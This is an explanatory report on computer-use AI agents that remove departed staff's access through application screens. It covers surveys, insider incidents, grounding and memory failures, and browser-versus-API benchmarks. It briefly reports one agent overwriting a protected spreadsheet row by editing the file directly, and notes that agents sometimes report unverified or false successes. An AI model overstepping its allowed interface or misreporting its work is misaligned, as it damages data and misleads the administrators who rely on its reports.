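# Computer-use agents for account administration: removing access through an application's own screens

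## Why removing a person's access is hard in some applications

Access revocation means ending a person's ability to use an application. When someone leaves or changes jobs, the organisation disables their account, removes the account's rights and closes any open sessions. If the organisation's central identity system can reach the application, software does most of this work without anyone opening the application. If it can't, a member of staff has to sign in and remove the person by hand through the application's own screens. Since 2024, AI developers have offered models, known as computer-use agents, that can work through the same screens.

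Suppose an employee who has accounts in 20 applications leaves a company. An account is an application's record of one user, containing a name or email address, a way to sign in, and a list of what that user may see and change. An administrator is a user who can create, change and remove other people's accounts, usually on pages that ordinary users don't see. If the company had no other way to remove the accounts, someone would have to visit those pages in all 20 applications.

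Most sizeable companies avoid this with an identity provider, such as Okta or Microsoft Entra, a central system that holds staff accounts and signs people in to other applications. Signing in to many applications through one identity provider is called single sign-on, or SSO. When the employee opens the expenses system, the expenses system sends the browser to the identity provider, which checks the password and perhaps a code from a phone, then sends the browser back with a signed statement of who the person is. Once the company disables the central account, the identity provider stops issuing these statements, so the employee can no longer sign in to any application through it.

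Single sign-on alone, however, leaves the employee's account in each application, with its rights intact and perhaps an older password that still works. Removing the account takes a second mechanism. An API (application programming interface) lets one program send commands to another without using the screen, and SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management) is a standard set of such commands for creating, changing and disabling accounts. To disable the employee's account in an application that supports SCIM, the identity provider finds the matching record there and sends a request that sets its "active" field to false. The application then blocks the account, although a session that is already open may continue. If 14 of the 20 applications work this way, one change in the identity provider disables 14 accounts.

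### Six applications out of reach

The remaining six of the 20 are disconnected applications, meaning the central identity system cannot manage their accounts automatically. That share matches the average in *The 2026 Ponemon Report* (2026), a survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, for Cerby, which sells software for this problem. Respondents said 30% of their applications were outside their identity systems and called 40% of those business-critical.

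The simplest reason is age, since an accounting program from the early 2000s may have no API. Rajiv Dewan, an identity specialist, gives further reasons in a list published by ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security managers. Building an API can cost more than it saves, as with a warehouse system that a contractor wrote for 30 users. The application may have no connection to the central platform, or no ready-made integration. Its owners sometimes refuse to hand over control because the data is sensitive, as is common with payroll. This last obstacle is organisational, so better software would not remove it.

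Price can also make access hard to remove. Some vendors include single sign-on or SCIM only in their expensive plans, so a company that chooses a project-tracking tool's cheaper plan ends up with a disconnected application. In Cerby's webinar *Identity Maturity and Disconnected Apps* (2026), its chief strategy officer, Matt Chiodi, put the usual surcharge for single sign-on at four to five times the price and the share of applications that support SCIM at 10 to 15%. These figures are rough guides at best, because Chiodi was recalling Cerby's own review of Microsoft's application catalogue from a year or two earlier, and Cerby benefits if the numbers are bad.

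Some accounts were set up without the IT department. A marketing team may have bought a design tool on a company card, or may run the company's social-media page through one login that five people know. To remove one person's access to a shared login, someone has to change the password and tell the other four. Chiodi said that most disconnected applications were ordinary finance, personnel and marketing systems, and only a minority were tools bought without IT's knowledge. Poor discipline about purchases therefore explains only part of the problem.

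### Tickets and recorded scripts

For these six applications, the usual substitute is a ticket, a request in the company's help-desk system. After the personnel department records the departure, the application's administrator receives a ticket, signs in, finds the account, disables it and closes the ticket. In the Ponemon survey, 51% of respondents said a departure leads to a manual ticket for their disconnected applications.

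Closing a ticket records that someone reported doing the work, but it doesn't confirm that the account was removed. *Unmanaged apps*, documentation from the identity vendor Ping Identity, describes a governance platform, the software in which a company reviews who has access to what, that has no live connection to disconnected applications. Staff upload lists of an application's accounts, as spreadsheet files or through the platform's own API. The platform compares each new list with the old one and marks any missing record for removal. If an administrator closes a ticket but forgets to remove the account, the platform cannot show the mistake until somebody exports a fresh list, and even then somebody has to read it.

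Manual work causes other problems besides mistakes. Several people on each application's team need administrator rights so that someone is always free to take a ticket, and as ISACA points out, every extra administrator adds an account worth stealing and a possible insider threat. Workload also delays removals, which makes short-term access impractical, because if a person needs an application for eight hours and the ticket takes two days, the control is useless. At large companies, this work can occupy a whole department. Chiodi described a healthcare company among the 50 largest in the United States where 25 people do it all day.

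Companies tried to automate access removal long before AI models could use a screen. They used robotic process automation (RPA), software that repeats a fixed sequence of actions on a screen. A developer records or writes the steps once, such as opening the Users page, searching for the departing person's email address, opening the menu beside the result, choosing the third item and confirming. The script finds each button by a technical label in the page's code, by its position or by a stored picture of it.

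All of those can change without notice. If a vendor renames a label, the script stops because it cannot find the button. A pop-up announcing a new feature can cover the search box. Errors that go undetected are worse. If the vendor adds an item to the menu, the third choice may now be "Reset password" instead of "Deactivate", and a script that goes by position will choose it. Someone has to notice each change and rewrite the steps. Cerby's *New Ponemon research reveals the risky IAM blind spot most organizations miss* (2026) calls such workarounds "often brittle", though Cerby sells a competing method. Among the 52% of survey respondents who used scripts, RPA or similar tools for disconnected applications, maintenance took teams an average of 31.2 hours a week, which is most of one full-time job.

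### How often removals come late

The FIDO Alliance's *Research Reveals 94% of Enterprises Claim They Can Revoke Employee Access* (2026) reports a survey of 500 IT and cybersecurity decision makers in the United States, Canada, Britain, France and Germany, all at organisations with 150 or more employees. Of these, 94% were confident they could revoke all of a leaver's access within 24 hours, but 35% reported delays or failures in doing so over the past two years. The alliance, an industry body that promotes sign-in without passwords, ran the study with HID, which sells identity cards and access systems.

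The question covered door badges as well as accounts, so some of the 35% may have had trouble only with a badge. Security Management's *Complex, Siloed Physical–Digital Identity Management Creates Fragile Security Posture* reported that 22% in the same study had suffered unauthorised access through orphaned or unrevoked credentials. Public bodies did worst on revocation, with 43% reporting failures. They also did 20% of their credential revocation by hand, more than double the rate in the technology sector. This is consistent with manual work causing the failures, though public bodies differ from technology companies in many other ways.

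The Ponemon survey asked 614 IT and security leaders at American organisations with more than 500 employees about disconnected applications. Cerby paid for the survey and describes Ponemon's design, data collection and analysis as independent. In the survey, 77% reported a security incident tied to such applications in the past two years. That figure covers weak and shared passwords as well as leavers whose access was never removed, so it doesn't measure missed removals alone. In the webinar, Chiodi gave more relevant figures, 49% for users who had not been offboarded and 36% for orphaned accounts, but as shares "of the time", so it is unclear whether they are percentages of companies, applications or departures.

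The audit results may be the more telling ones, since someone other than the respondents judged the audits. Security Boulevard's *Survey Sees Little Progress Made on Automating Identity Management* reports that 63% of respondents had failed an audit because of gaps in securing disconnected applications, and only 34% could consistently produce accurate records of who had access.

Evidence that the problem is growing is mixed. In the same survey, 58% reported more disconnected applications than a year before, and the share with an incident rose from 52% in an earlier survey to 77%. But the average number of disconnected applications per organisation was similar in both surveys. Cerby's *2023 Ponemon Report* (2023), based on the earlier survey of 595 practitioners, gave an average of 96, and the 2026 responses suggest about 90 (30% of roughly 300 applications). The two surveys had different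 respondents.

Self-reports like these can show that late and missed removals are familiar to a large share of organisations. They can't show how often a removal goes wrong, which we would need to know to judge whether an agent does better than a person. A company with 100 leavers in two years and 20 accounts per leaver has 2,000 removals to make. If each fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^2000, which reaches 35% when *p* is about one in 4,600. With ten leavers, the same 35% would mean that about one removal in 460 fails. The survey result is consistent with either failure rate, and each seems low.

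Unnoticed failures, by contrast, lead surveys to undercount, because nobody reports a forgotten account that nobody has found. Many companies know that they don't check for such accounts. A post on the site of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, reports that 58% of teams said former employees had kept access after leaving, and a further 23% could not tell. People therefore do fail at this task, but how often is poorly measured. The 94% figure is also less odd than it looks, because a manager can be right that the company is able to remove everyone's access within a day even if it has sometimes failed to do so.

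### Former employees who still had access

Removing access within a day can still be too slow. Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, twin brothers, worked for a Washington company that supplied software to more than 45 federal agencies and hosted data for some of them. The company dismissed both in an online meeting on 18 February 2025, after discovering that Sohaib had a felony conviction. According to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*, the brothers immediately set out to harm their employer and its government customers, and deleted about 96 databases over several hours. A jury convicted Sohaib in May 2026 of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, among other charges.

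Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reported that the company deactivated Sohaib's network access and Windows account during the call but left Muneeb's working, and that Muneeb spent the next 56 minutes issuing commands. No old or obscure application was to blame, and the company was able to disable an account in time, since it did so for Sohaib. It could have closed Muneeb's account that evening and still counted, under the FIDO Alliance's question, as an organisation that revokes access within 24 hours.

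A smaller case is closer to the disconnected application, and involves a kind of system that few people would consider a major security risk. Disney dismissed Michael Scheuer, who managed the production of its restaurant menus, in June 2024. Dark Reading's *Ex-Disney Employee Charged With Hacking Menu Database* reports the allegation that Scheuer's work credentials still worked in an outside contractor's menu-creation system, where Scheuer changed the fonts to unreadable symbols. In a plea agreement that Court Watch reported, Scheuer admitted to breaching the network and altering peanut-allergy information.

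Removing a person's accounts is necessary to end their access, but it can be insufficient when that person helped build the system. Reuters' *South Korea blames Coupang data breach on management failure, not sophisticated attack* (2026) describes the findings of a government-led investigation into a breach at the South Korean retailer. An engineer who had helped build Coupang's sign-in system left in November 2024. The science ministry accused the engineer of stealing a signing key, the secret used to mark login tokens as genuine, and Coupang did not immediately invalidate the key. From April to November 2025, the engineer used it to forge tokens and open customers' accounts without a proper login, exposing the data of about 33.7 million people. *South Korea fines Coupang record $409 million for data breach* (Eom and Kang, 2026) reports that the fine was the country's largest ever for a breach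 of personal data. Disabling every account in the engineer's name would still have left the key valid.

### What a computer-use agent adds

A computer-use agent is an AI model in a loop that observes a program's screen and acts on it by clicking, typing and scrolling. It could handle Friday's six leftover accounts without an API or SCIM support, because it works on the same administration pages as the person who now takes the ticket. It can start from an ordinary written request. Because it looks at the screen before each action, a renamed button or new menu item may not stop it, as it would a recorded script. But the agent needs an administrator's login, which makes it another of the privileged users who worried Dewan, and a model's flexibility has its own drawback. Cerby, whose product is for applications without API or SCIM support, uses AI to build its connections to them but runs the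 removals as fixed sequences because, according to Chiodi, a model asked the same question three times gives three different answers.

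## How an agent operates a program through its screen

A computer-use agent consists of an AI model and a harness, the software that supplies the model with screenshots, carries out its actions and enforces limits. The model receives text and images and returns only text, such as a request for a left click at a point 640 pixels from the left edge and 180 from the top. The harness then performs the click in the application.

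### The control loop

The harness sends the model a goal, such as "Deactivate Dana Whitlock's account", and a picture of the screen. The model replies with an action. The harness performs it, captures the screen again, adds the action and the new picture to the history, and sends the full history back to the model. *Computer use tool*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, describes this cycle as repeating until the model replies without requesting an action or the harness reaches a limit on the number of rounds. The agent may therefore stop before the task is finished, either because the model wrongly judges it complete or because the harness reaches the limit.

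Researchers write the model's part in this as a policy, a rule for choosing the next action:

*a*ₜ ∼ π( · | *g*, *o*₁, *a*₁, *o*₂, *a*₂, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ)

Here *g* is the goal and *t* is the current turn number. Each *o* is an observation, which is whatever the harness sent about the screen at that turn, and each *a* is an action. The policy π is the model, which assigns a probability to every possible action given everything to the right of the bar. The sign ∼ means the agent draws its action from those probabilities, so the same request on the same page can lead to different clicks on different days. Chiodi objected to letting a model run removals for this reason.

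The model has only observations of the application, whose actual state is not in the formula. An observation can omit a row further down the page or be three seconds out of date. Many of the failures described below come from such differences between the observation and the actual state.

An agent chooses from a short list of actions. OpenAI's tool has nine: click, double-click, scroll, type, wait, press a key, drag, move the pointer and take a screenshot. Anthropic's has 17, including zoom, right-click, middle-click, and separate actions for holding down a key or the left mouse button.

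Agents that work this way are recent. Early web agents, in the late 2010s, practised on small artificial pages, and many later ones read a page's code instead of an image of it. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested people and models on 369 tasks on real desktops. People completed more than 72% and the best model 12%, largely because models could not find the right place to click and lacked knowledge of how the programs worked. In October 2024 Anthropic released a preview of computer use with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the programmer Simon Willison noted could accept a screenshot as input and return the coordinates of points in it. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which ran a browser using a model trained for the purpose. General-purpose models that accept screen control as one tool among several have since replaced both. OpenAI shut down its specialised computer-use-preview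 model in July 2026, according to Orgo, which sells virtual computers for agents.

### Screenshots, accessibility trees and page source

Each row of an application's user list might end in a three-dot button that opens a menu. The harness can present this button to the model in three ways.

In a screenshot, the button is a small patch of grey pixels. The model gets roughly what a person would see, including colours, layout and any dialog that covers the button. It misses anything that is off the screen or appears only between two captures, and it gets an icon's name only if the page prints one. Screenshots work for any program that draws on a screen, including the old accounting program with no API. However, Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) warns that the operating system, rather than the web page, draws some drop-down menus. A picture of the page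 leaves out such a menu even when the model has just opened it.

An accessibility tree is a structured list of the elements on a page. Browsers and operating systems maintain it for screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind people. The three-dot button might appear there as `button "More actions for Dana Whitlock" ref_47`, and the model can specify a click on `ref_47` without giving coordinates. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* recommends such references wherever the tree is usable, because they still work when the layout shifts. A tree also often uses fewer tokens than a screenshot. Tokens are the small units of text or image that a model processes and that developers pay for.

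However, the tree's usefulness depends on the application's code. If the developer never named the button, the tree may contain 25 entries that read only `button`. Trees often lack useful entries for embedded frames from other sites, remote-desktop windows and anything the page draws on a canvas, a blank area that it fills with its own graphics. They can also leave out most of a long list if the page creates only the rows in view, as some user lists do.

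Page source is the HTML from which the browser builds the page. It may contain details missing from the other two views, such as each user's internal number, which helps distinguish employees who share a name. But it is long and full of styling and scripts, and it doesn't reliably show what is visible. In the source, a "Delete" button inside a closed menu can look much like one on the open page. Playwright, a tool for automating browsers, describes its accessibility snapshots as "far cheaper" than either page source or screenshots. Desktop programs have no page source.

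Many agents combine these views. Anthropic's browser tool, for instance, gives the model both the tree and screenshots, so the model can click an element by its reference where possible and by its coordinates elsewhere.

### Finding the right place to click

After the model selects the action of opening Dana's menu, it has to locate the button. This step, called grounding, means finding the exact place on the screen that an action refers to. An agent working from screenshots does this by outputting a pair of coordinates.

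Some grounding errors come from the harness. Models accept images only up to a certain size, so the harness often shrinks the screenshot first. If it reduces a screen of 2560 by 1440 pixels to 1280 by 720, it has to double the coordinates of the model's clicks, so that (590, 206) becomes (1180, 412). If it doesn't, every click lands too far up and to the left and, as Orgo points out, no error appears. On a user list, the click may land in another user's row.

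Shrinking also removes detail. In Anthropic's example, a checkbox 16 pixels wide on a screen 3840 pixels across is about 5 pixels wide after the reduction to 1280. The zoom action recovers this detail by returning one region of the screen at full resolution, so the model can read small text or tell two icons apart before it clicks.

*ScreenSpot-Pro* (2025) is the test most often used to compare models on this skill. Each question pairs a high-resolution screenshot with a short description of one element, and the model passes if the point it gives falls inside that element. Most of the screenshots come from professional software for programming, design, engineering and science, which has dense toolbars and tiny targets. Others show office programs and operating-system screens.

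Scores have risen quickly. In October 2025, *GUI-Spotlight* (2025) reported 52.8% for a small specialised model, which beat others of its size. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 92.7% for the new model, 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 87.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, all without tools. The rise from 52.8% is partly due to the newer models' size, but the gap of almost 16 points between the two OpenAI models is a real advance.

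If an agent hit its target 92.7% of the time and its errors were independent, it would make ten clicks in a row without a miss only 47% of the time (0.927^10). It should do better on administration pages, where buttons are usually larger than in engineering software. Anthropic reports that clicks on ordinary buttons and input fields are reliable at suitable resolutions. The agent also sees the result of most clicks and can correct a miss. ScreenSpot-Pro doesn't test whether the model has chosen the right element, or whether that element will still be in place by the time the agent clicks.

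### Six turns on a user list

The following example uses an invented application that has 312 users and lists them 25 to a page, starting with the most recently active. The agent works only from screenshots.

1. The screenshot shows 25 names, a search box and the text "1–25 of 312". The model asks for a click on the box and types "Whitlock". An agent that reads the list instead of searching may conclude that Dana has no account, because the other 287 users are on pages it hasn't opened.

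2. The next screenshot shows the same 25 names, since the server hasn't answered yet. The right action is to wait a second and look again. A hasty agent takes the old list for the search result.

3. Three people called Whitlock appear, and each row ends in a row of icons without labels, among them a key and three dots. The model moves the pointer over the dots, which brings up the label "More actions". An agent that guesses from the shapes may click the key and send someone a password reset.

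4. The model asks for a click on the dots in Dana's row, the second. While it was choosing, another Whitlock signed in, rose to the top of the table and pushed Dana down to third place. The click lands exactly where the model aimed and opens the wrong person's menu.

5. Suppose the table stays still and Dana's menu opens, offering "Edit", "Reset password" and "Deactivate". The model asks for a click on "Deactivate". Before the click arrives, a panel announcing a new feature slides over the menu, and the click opens the announcement. The agent has to notice this, close the panel and open the menu again.

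6. A dialog asks "Deactivate Dana Whitlock?" and the model clicks the button to confirm. A green message, "User deactivated", appears for two seconds and is gone before the next screenshot. An agent that never saw it may try again. If the vanished message was an error, the agent may report a success that never happened.

The pop-up and the re-sorting table both cause agents to misclick because the screen changes after the screenshot is taken, so reading the screenshot more accurately would not help. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), XLANG Lab's successor to the 2024 benchmark, reports this failure in a travel-booking task with a constantly moving promotional pop-up that a person can close easily. The agents located the close button correctly in the screenshot, but it had moved by the time they clicked.

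The harness can catch some of these errors. A sample program in OpenAI's current developer guide measures the target's position again just before clicking and cancels the click if the target has moved. References from an accessibility tree also help, because a click on `ref_47` still reaches Dana's button after it moves to a new row. These references can still fail if the page reuses the same 25 row elements and fills them with different people's details.

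Slow pages are harder to guard against. The harness in the *OSWORLD 2.0* tests paused for three seconds after every action, but an overloaded server can take longer. To avoid missing messages, the agent can check the screen again. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude sometimes assumes, without checking, that an action worked, and suggests instructing the model to take a screenshot after each step and state whether the step succeeded.

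### Memory over hundreds of turns

One removal may take a dozen turns, but an agent that works through a month's leavers in one session will take hundreds, and each turn adds to the history in the formula. A model can take in only a limited amount of material at once, called its context window. Anthropic puts a screenshot at 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, so fewer than 100 screenshots, together with the instructions, tool descriptions and other text, can fill a window of 200,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 actions for the tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0*, which take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. If every action produced a screenshot of 1,500 tokens, the screenshots alone would use 477,000 tokens.

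The harness therefore has to replace the full history with something shorter. The simplest method is to keep recent screenshots and discard the rest. In May 2026, Anthropic advised keeping the last three and replacing older ones with a placeholder in groups of 25. For tasks of more than about 50 actions, it advised adding a summary written by a model, with the user's instructions copied word for word, because an agent that loses them drifts from the task.

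Methods are changing fast, and some of that advice is already out of date. In its documentation, Anthropic now advises developers using its newest models to shrink old screenshots and rely on summaries rather than delete the screenshots, because each deletion also invalidates reasoning that the model stored in later turns. OpenAI has added a different method to Codex, its coding agent, in which GPT-6 Astra keeps running notes and can search earlier parts of the session for details that the notes omit.

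Whatever the method, the model chooses each action from the goal, the latest observation and a condensed memory *m*ₜ, so the formula becomes *a*ₜ ∼ π( · | *g*, *m*ₜ, *o*ₜ). Anything missing from *m*ₜ can no longer affect the choice. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, agents read the rules and receipts for an expense claim correctly but lost some of the details before submitting it. The agents in that analysis were mostly earlier models than GPT-6 Astra, which scores higher on the benchmark, but the same problem could occur in account work. A summary might keep "deactivate the nine people on this list" but drop "leave Priya's account until Friday". Starting a new session for each leaver avoids much of the problem, because one person's removal rarely depends on another's.

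### Batches and code

Every turn requires a call to the model, which takes time, and the page may change during that time. A batched action is a short sequence of actions that the model requests in a single turn, such as clicking the search box, typing a name and taking a screenshot. In the *OSWORLD 2.0* tests, batching cut the average number of turns per task for Claude Opus 4.8 from 190 to 103, although the total number of actions rose from about 190 to 482. Cost per task barely changed, and slightly more tasks succeeded.

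The harness runs a batch in order. If one action fails, it skips the rest and reports them as not executed. An action fails only if the harness could not carry it out, so a click that lands in the wrong row counts as a success, and the batch continues on the wrong person's menu. Anthropic recommends batches for steps that don't depend on one another's visible results, such as filling in several fields of a form. On the invented user list, it would be reckless to batch opening the menu, choosing "Deactivate" and confirming, because the model would confirm without seeing the name in the dialog. If a harness requires a person's approval for important actions, it has to request approval before each action in a batch, because a check once per turn could be too late.

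A model can do still more in one turn by writing code. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recommends having the model write short programs for the harness to run, with the tool for individual clicks as an alternative. A program could go through the 13 pages of the user list in one turn, compare each email address with Dana's and stop at the match. It would compare the addresses character by character, whereas a model reading a screenshot might confuse a lower-case L with a 1.

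Some of this code only moves the mouse, so the agent still depends on the screen. Other code acts directly on the page's elements, or bypasses the application and edits its files. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its effort to code, files and APIs, while Claude Opus 4.7 devoted 37% to those and 37% to the screen.

One task shows how each style can go wrong. Both models had to record approved purchases in a spreadsheet while new messages kept changing the rules. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed one of the approvals. The researchers ran each model once and caution that a model's style and its ability are hard to separate, so this example illustrates the styles but doesn't rank the models.

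### Pages that help or hinder agents

The page's design contributed to several of the failures on the user list. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents*, tried to measure how much the page matters. They began with Jakob Nielsen's ten usability heuristics, which are widely used rules of thumb for designing software for people. Five of these, including consistency and error prevention, seemed to help agents as well as people. The other five could cause trouble for agents. For example, minimalist design favours icons without labels, and feedback that is obvious to a person watching continuously may appear and disappear between two screenshots.

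The researchers proposed four additions:

- Keep important information visible, with larger buttons and with labels that don't depend on hovering.
- Keep layouts and controls consistent from one part of the program to the next.
- Provide explicit controls for moving forward, going back and recovering at each step.
- Supply simple documentation, with common procedures written out as steps an agent can follow.

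To test them, Liu and colleagues built versions of a word processor that had the same 63 functions but different designs. The baseline versions followed Nielsen's heuristics alone. Three agents attempted the same tasks on both designs, with at most 30 steps per task. The agents were Qwen3-VL, a small general model; OpenCUA, a small model specialised in computer use; and Agent-S3, which uses one model to plan and another to locate the targets.

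| Agent | Success and average time, baseline design | Success and average time, all four additions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 13%, 129 seconds | 59%, 62 seconds |
| OpenCUA | 12%, 224 seconds | 54%, 149 seconds |
| Agent-S3 | 21%, 280 seconds | 61%, 140 seconds |

These are large gains for a change made only to the interface. An ordinary application would probably gain less, since the researchers designed tasks around the parts of the interface they had changed. The agents were also weak by current standards, and a model that already finds 92.7% of tiny targets would benefit less from bigger buttons.

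When the researchers made information more visible, the share of Agent-S3's runs that failed through grounding errors fell from 42% to 12%, but the share that failed through faulty reasoning rose from 25% to 37%. This is probably because agents that could now hit the right button got far enough to make other mistakes. A language model classified the failures, and human reviewers found the same shift, though a smaller one.

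The changes don't seem to make the pages much worse for human users. Four volunteers compared screenshots of the two designs and mostly rated them equal, but they didn't work with the pages themselves.

A company that rents a disconnected application usually can't redesign it, but an administrator could add a written procedure for each application to the agent's instructions. Documentation and written procedures produced the largest gain of any single addition, raising Qwen3-VL's success on the relevant tasks from 3% to 38%. Zooming in with the browser makes small targets easier to hit. If the application allows it, sorting the user list by name instead of recent activity would prevent the mistake at turn four.

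## When to use the screen, an API, a command line or a recorded script

Before a company has an agent use an application's screens, it should find out what other routes to the account exist. Some disconnected applications have an API that nobody has linked to the identity provider, and the project-tracking tool whose vendor keeps SCIM for the expensive plan may be one of them. An agent could sometimes deactivate Dana Whitlock's account by sending one line of text instead of making a dozen clicks.

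### Four routes to the same change

With an API, a program sends a request such as "set user 4127 to inactive" and gets back a code showing whether it succeeded. On a command line, an administrator or a program enters the instruction as text, either in a tool that came with the application or in a general program such as curl, which sends API requests. A recorded script and a live agent both go through the application's screens.

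| Route | Reach | Cost and speed | Predictability | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live agent on the screen | Almost any application a person can operate | Highest cost per removal, often a minute or more | Varies between runs, but copes with some page changes | Clicks and screenshots that someone has to interpret |
| API call from fixed code | Applications with a suitable API | Close to free and almost instant, once a developer has written the code | Same request every time | The exact request and the reply |
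| Command line | Applications with an administration tool or an API | As for an API, or more if a model writes the commands | Depends on who writes the commands | The text of each command and its output |
| Recorded script | Applications whose screens rarely change | Cheap to run, expensive to maintain | Same steps every time, even when the page has changed | A list of steps, with screenshots if the developer adds them |

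Besides choosing a route, such as the screen or an API, a company has to decide whether fixed code or a model will choose each action. These decisions are separate, because fixed code can also click buttons and a model with access to an API may still write different requests on different days. Arguments about agents often treat them as one.

### Browser against terminal on 729 tasks

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest comparison of routes. Most of the researchers work at ServiceNow, which sells software for running IT departments and help desks. They gave agents 330 tasks on ServiceNow's platform, 192 on GitLab, where programmers store and review code, and 207 on ERPNext, which handles accounts, stock and sales. The tasks included creating a user, ordering a laptop and sorting a list. After each task, they checked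 the platform's records, or the agent's answer if the task was a question.

They built three kinds of agent on the same models. The browser agent read and clicked on pages using Playwright. The terminal agent wrote its own commands on a command line and had a folder for its files. The third agent had a catalogue of ready-made tools, each for one operation such as creating a ticket. It used them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to other software.

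| Model | Browser agent: success, cost per task | Terminal agent: success, cost per task | Ready-made tools: success, cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.2%, $3.29 | 72.7%, $0.56 | 32.9%, $0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.9%, $3.97 | 78.7%, $1.22 | 39.2%, $0.58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.4%, $0.43 | 73.5%, $0.19 | 38.8%, $0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.9%, $0.69 | 77.5%, $0.09 | 37.1%, $0.11 |

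Each success rate near 80% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the differences between the browser and terminal agents on three of the four models could be due to chance. Only Gemini did clearly better in the terminal. The browser agents cost two to eight times as much because the model had to process long page descriptions and screenshots. They also took longer, averaging 106 to 123 seconds per task, compared with 53 to 96 for the terminal agents.

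The total costs are small despite those ratios. A company with 100 leavers a year and six disconnected applications per leaver has 600 removals to make each year. At Opus 4.6's average prices, they would cost about $2,400 through the browser and $730 through the terminal.

The 22 ERPNext tasks that involved deleting, cancelling or disabling something were the most like access removal. Averaged over the four models, the terminal agent completed 96.6% of these and the browser agent 92.0%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The agent with ready-made tools completed 50%, and it had no tool for deleting anything.

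Bechard and colleagues conclude that companies should use a terminal agent by default and add a browser for the few tasks that need one. Their follow-up suggests that most of the benefit comes from the API. When they gave a model a single tool that could send any API request, but no command line, it did as well as the terminal agent for about a quarter of the cost or less. In the ServiceNow tests with Sonnet 4.6, 97.3% of the terminal agent's commands were API requests.

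The browser was much better for a few tasks. ServiceNow lets an administrator temporarily act as another user, which takes two clicks. The terminal agent sent a request to what looked like the right address and received a success code, but nothing changed because the feature depends on cookies stored in the browser. The terminal agent failed all of these tasks, while the browser agent completed 95%. Access removal could have the same problem if an application offers "sign out of all devices" only as a button. With Opus 4.6, an agent with both a browser and a terminal reached 83.0% on ServiceNow, ahead of either alone, but the combination brought no gain with Sonnet 4.6.

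All three platforms in the study had an API, so the results can't settle what to do about an application without one. An accounting program from the early 2000s, for example, may have nothing for a terminal agent to send commands to. The browser agents' scores are encouraging for such cases, because they show that an agent can work through the screen without losing much accuracy. But those agents used web applications that gave them an accessibility tree, and an agent using an old desktop program may have only pixels to work from.

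Using an API doesn't make a model predictable either. The ServiceNow tasks came in 33 types with ten variants each. With Opus 4.6, the terminal agent completed all ten variants for only 40.6% of the types, and the browser agent for 48.4%. With Gemini, the terminal agent was ahead, at 33.3% against 12.1%. Newer models should do better, but the researchers warn that an automation that works four times out of five still needs supervision, and that applies whether the agent uses an API or the screen.

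For removing access, the strongest argument in the study for APIs may be the record they leave. The researchers searched the logs for changes nobody had asked for. They could do this for the terminal agent, whose requests show what they change, but not for the browser agent, because in its log a click that submits a form looks the same as a click that opens a menu. An auditor checking whether a browser agent had changed anyone's access besides Dana's would have the same difficulty.

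### Do errors build up on the screen?

A common objection to screen agents is that they need too many steps. Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *World of Workflows* that such agents rarely represent real-world use because they bring long sequences of actions and compounding errors. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time and can't recover from mistakes would complete 20 steps only 67% of the time.

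Gupta and colleagues make this point in passing and did not test it, since their agents used MCP tools. Figures from Bechard and colleagues allow a rough check. With Sonnet 4.6, the terminal agent averaged 10.8 actions per task and completed 72.7% of tasks, which would imply a success rate of about 97.1% per action. At that rate, the browser agent, which averaged 20.2 actions, should have completed about 55% of tasks, but it completed 72.2%. Agents evidently notice and correct many of their mistakes, and a single click may also be easier to get right than an API request.

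The objection is stronger for weaker models. With Gemma 4, a small model that a company could run on its own computers, the browser agent completed 25.0% of tasks and the terminal agent 46.1%. A company that wants to avoid sending its administration pages to outside AI providers may therefore have to accept a less reliable agent.

Gupta and colleagues' main finding was that agents miss the automatic changes their actions trigger, which is a problem for API users too. Their copy of ServiceNow contained more than 4,000 business rules and 55 workflows that make such changes. In one example, an agent assigns extra equipment to a user. This triggers a rule that lowers the user's security clearance, and a second rule then removes items that exceed the new clearance. The agent sees only that its request succeeded. When the researchers showed agents a log of every database change, task success rose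 by as much as seven times. Deactivating an employee could trigger similar rules, such as one that reassigns her open cases, and neither an API success code nor a green message on the screen would show that this had happened.

### Sellers disagree about live agents

Cerby's *Agentic AI vs. Disconnected Apps* states Chiodi's objection to live agents more strongly. It argues that account changes have to run the same way every time, because in this kind of work "a different result on a different day is a security incident".

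Redblock sells AI agents for the same job. Its AWS Marketplace listing, *Redblock Identity Execution for Disconnected Apps*, describes software that creates, changes and removes accounts in applications without API or SCIM support, using no custom connectors or RPA. The software runs in the customer's own cloud environment and is priced by the number of applications. According to the listing, it verifies every action in the application and logs each one as evidence.

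Redblock presents this as an extension of identity systems such as SailPoint, Okta and Microsoft Entra, but the connections differ. SailPoint's *Enhancing Identity Governance with Redblock’s AI-Powered Connector for Disconnected Applications* lists a connector that can create, disable and remove accounts. Redblock supports the connector, and SailPoint recommends its own connectors wherever they exist. Okta's *Redblock AI* describes an integration that lets staff sign in to Redblock's console. This sign-in integration is not evidence that disabling someone in Okta makes Redblock remove their other accounts.

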